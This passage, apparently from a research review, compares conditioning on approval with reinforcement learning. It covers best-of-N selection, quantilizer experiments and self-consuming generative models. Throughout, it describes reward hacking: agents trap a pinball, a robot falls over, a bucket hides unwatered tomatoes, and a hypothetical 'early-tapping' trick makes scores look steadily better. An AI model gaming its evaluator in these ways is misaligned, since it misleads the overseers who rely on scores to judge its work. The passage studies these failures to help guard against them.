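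The result can be even worse if the evaluator is least reliable about bad answers. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that extreme scores then come from the quality level where the errors vary most, even if the errors are normally distributed. If that level is below average, strict selection does worse than picking answers at random. Good overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. In one simulation where strict selection failed, the evaluator still ranked pairs of answers correctly about 83% of the time. As in Russo's analysis of cut-offs, a stricter criterion helps only while it still ranks behaviours in roughly the right order.

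### What real reward models select

Gui and colleagues study best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. It is closely related to conditioning. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at score rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Then

- best-of-N has an average quality of ∫ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du, over all ranks
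- an ideal model conditioned on the top fraction q has an average quality of (1/q) ∫ Q(u) du, over ranks from 1 − q to 1.

Best-of-N and conditioning both depend only on the same curve, mostly near its top. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same limit as conditioning on the top 1%. Gui and colleagues also measure how far the average quality of the top-ranked answers exceeds the overall average. Ideal conditioning on the same fraction would achieve this improvement, so their measurements are evidence about conditioning too.

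In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, and several reward models scored them. When one reward model, Tulu, was given both the question and the answer, the 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, its top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. A model perfectly conditioned on those top scores would have become worse at maths. Best-of-N sampling was most accurate with 4 answers, and 6 points less accurate with 256.

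This failure required hiding the question, which no sensible developer would do on purpose. Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models using public collections of answers. Failures at the highest scores were rare and occurred only in code generation. But these collections contain only 32 answers per prompt, too few to test a threshold as strict as the top 0.1%.

Two other papers also locate the danger in unusual answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that rare, extreme scores can dominate selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that a reward model may be accurate only on typical answers, and it penalises atypical ones before choosing the best. This gives best-of-N some of the restraint that supporters of conditioning hope to get from imitation.

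### Do conditioned models exploit evaluators less?

Carey ran one of the few experiments that compare imitation of high scorers with reinforcement learning on deliberately flawed scores. There were three simulated tasks:

| Task | What the score rewarded | What reinforcement learning did |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley to a finish line | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
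| Making a one-legged robot hop forward | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Playing video pinball without a known trick | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers were networks that cloned only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning got high scores but low true performance on all three tasks, and the quantilizers' true performance was better.

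The quantilizers mostly didn't beat plain imitation, though. On the hopping task, cloning the top 1% of demonstrations was much better than cloning everything, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theory's guarantees applied only to the pinball task. So the experiment supports the claim that imitation resists exploitation, but only weakly supports the claim that asking for high scores adds something useful. It also tested filtered cloning, not a network that takes a target score as input.

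For language models, the closest evidence points the other way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared best-of-N sampling with PPO. When the two methods reached the same average reward-model score, human judges found their summaries about equally good, even though PPO had moved further from the original model. In that experiment, the reward-model score was a better guide to quality than the method or the distance from the original model.

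The control-token experiments on offensive language don't settle whether conditioning on approval is safer than maximising it, because the same classifier supplied the labels and graded the results. Inoculation prompting works only on habits that the developer already knows about.

A direct test would train a score-conditioned model and a reinforcement learning model on the same flawed reward model, push both toward higher scores, and compare the true quality of their outputs at equal scores. It would include best-of-N as a third method. Supporters of conditioning have suggested such tests since 2022. One would use a small simulated garden where a robot can put a bucket on its head so that every tomato looks watered. Another would check how soon a model discovers a bug in the game Qbert that gives unlimited points. Few such results have been published, so the claim that conditioned models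 exploit evaluators less rests mainly on theory and a few small experiments.

### Imitator or slow optimiser?

A model conditioned on approval can resemble an imitator of people's best-rated behaviour or a slow optimiser of ratings. It is more like an imitator when it trains once on human behaviour and is then asked for a score that people often achieve. It becomes more like an optimiser as the requested score rises and it trains on more of its own output.

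*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for the second description. The paper starts from a common practice on image-generation websites, where a program offers four pictures and the user picks one to enlarge. The chosen pictures end up in datasets that developers use to train new models. This training never maximises a reward, and it leaves out the pictures that users rejected.

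If users choose among K pictures with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is how much they like each one, and each new model trains only on the chosen pictures, then the average of exp(r) rises every round towards its maximum and less popular pictures disappear. With very many pictures per choice, t rounds of this imitation give exactly the same result as KL-penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1/t, so the equivalent penalty after ten rounds is a tenth as strong as after one.

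When each choice is among four pictures, a kind of picture can become at most four times as common in a round. A kind that starts at one in 10,000 could take over after seven rounds, though it would usually take longer.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this with small images of ten kinds of object. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and retrained on 2,500 selected from them. When the selection favoured airplanes, the model collapsed towards producing only airplanes over ten rounds. When the selection favoured images that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed, some kinds of object still became much more common than others because the classifier was more confident about them.

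Mixing in original data slowed the drift. When two-thirds of each round's data were real images, the ten kinds stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off. The theory also gives a condition under which original data permanently limit the change. If a share w of the data comes from selected outputs and wK is less than 1, no kind of output can ever become more than

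(1 − w) / (1 − wK)

times as common as in the original data. With four pictures per choice and one-sixth of the data from selected outputs, this maximum is 2.5.

This condition is hard to meet when selection is strict. Even if half of the training data stays human, as supporters of conditioning have suggested, the early-tapping trick could spread quickly if the other half imitates the top 1% of the model's latest attempts. It could rise from 0.01% of the data to 0.5% after one round, 25% after two and 50% after three. With top-1% selection, the limit would be permanent only if model-generated attempts made up less than 1% of the data.

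The evaluators may also become unreliable or change their preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect a model if some of the selection is malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies how people's preferences shift in response to the model's output, and what follows. If the model and its raters drift together, high approval no longer shows that the raters would have approved before their preferences shifted.

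Luo and colleagues' language model gave shorter and shorter answers, which was a small example of this optimisation in practice. The newer robot models also train partly on earlier robots' attempts, so they no longer imitate only people.

The slow spread of early tapping is still useful if people use the extra time to catch it. When each round imitates the top half of attempts, early tapping could reach at most 1.3% of deliveries after seven rounds. But those deliveries would score very well throughout, so a reviewer who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement. To detect early tapping, someone would have to compare the recorded delivery times with when the parcels actually arrived.
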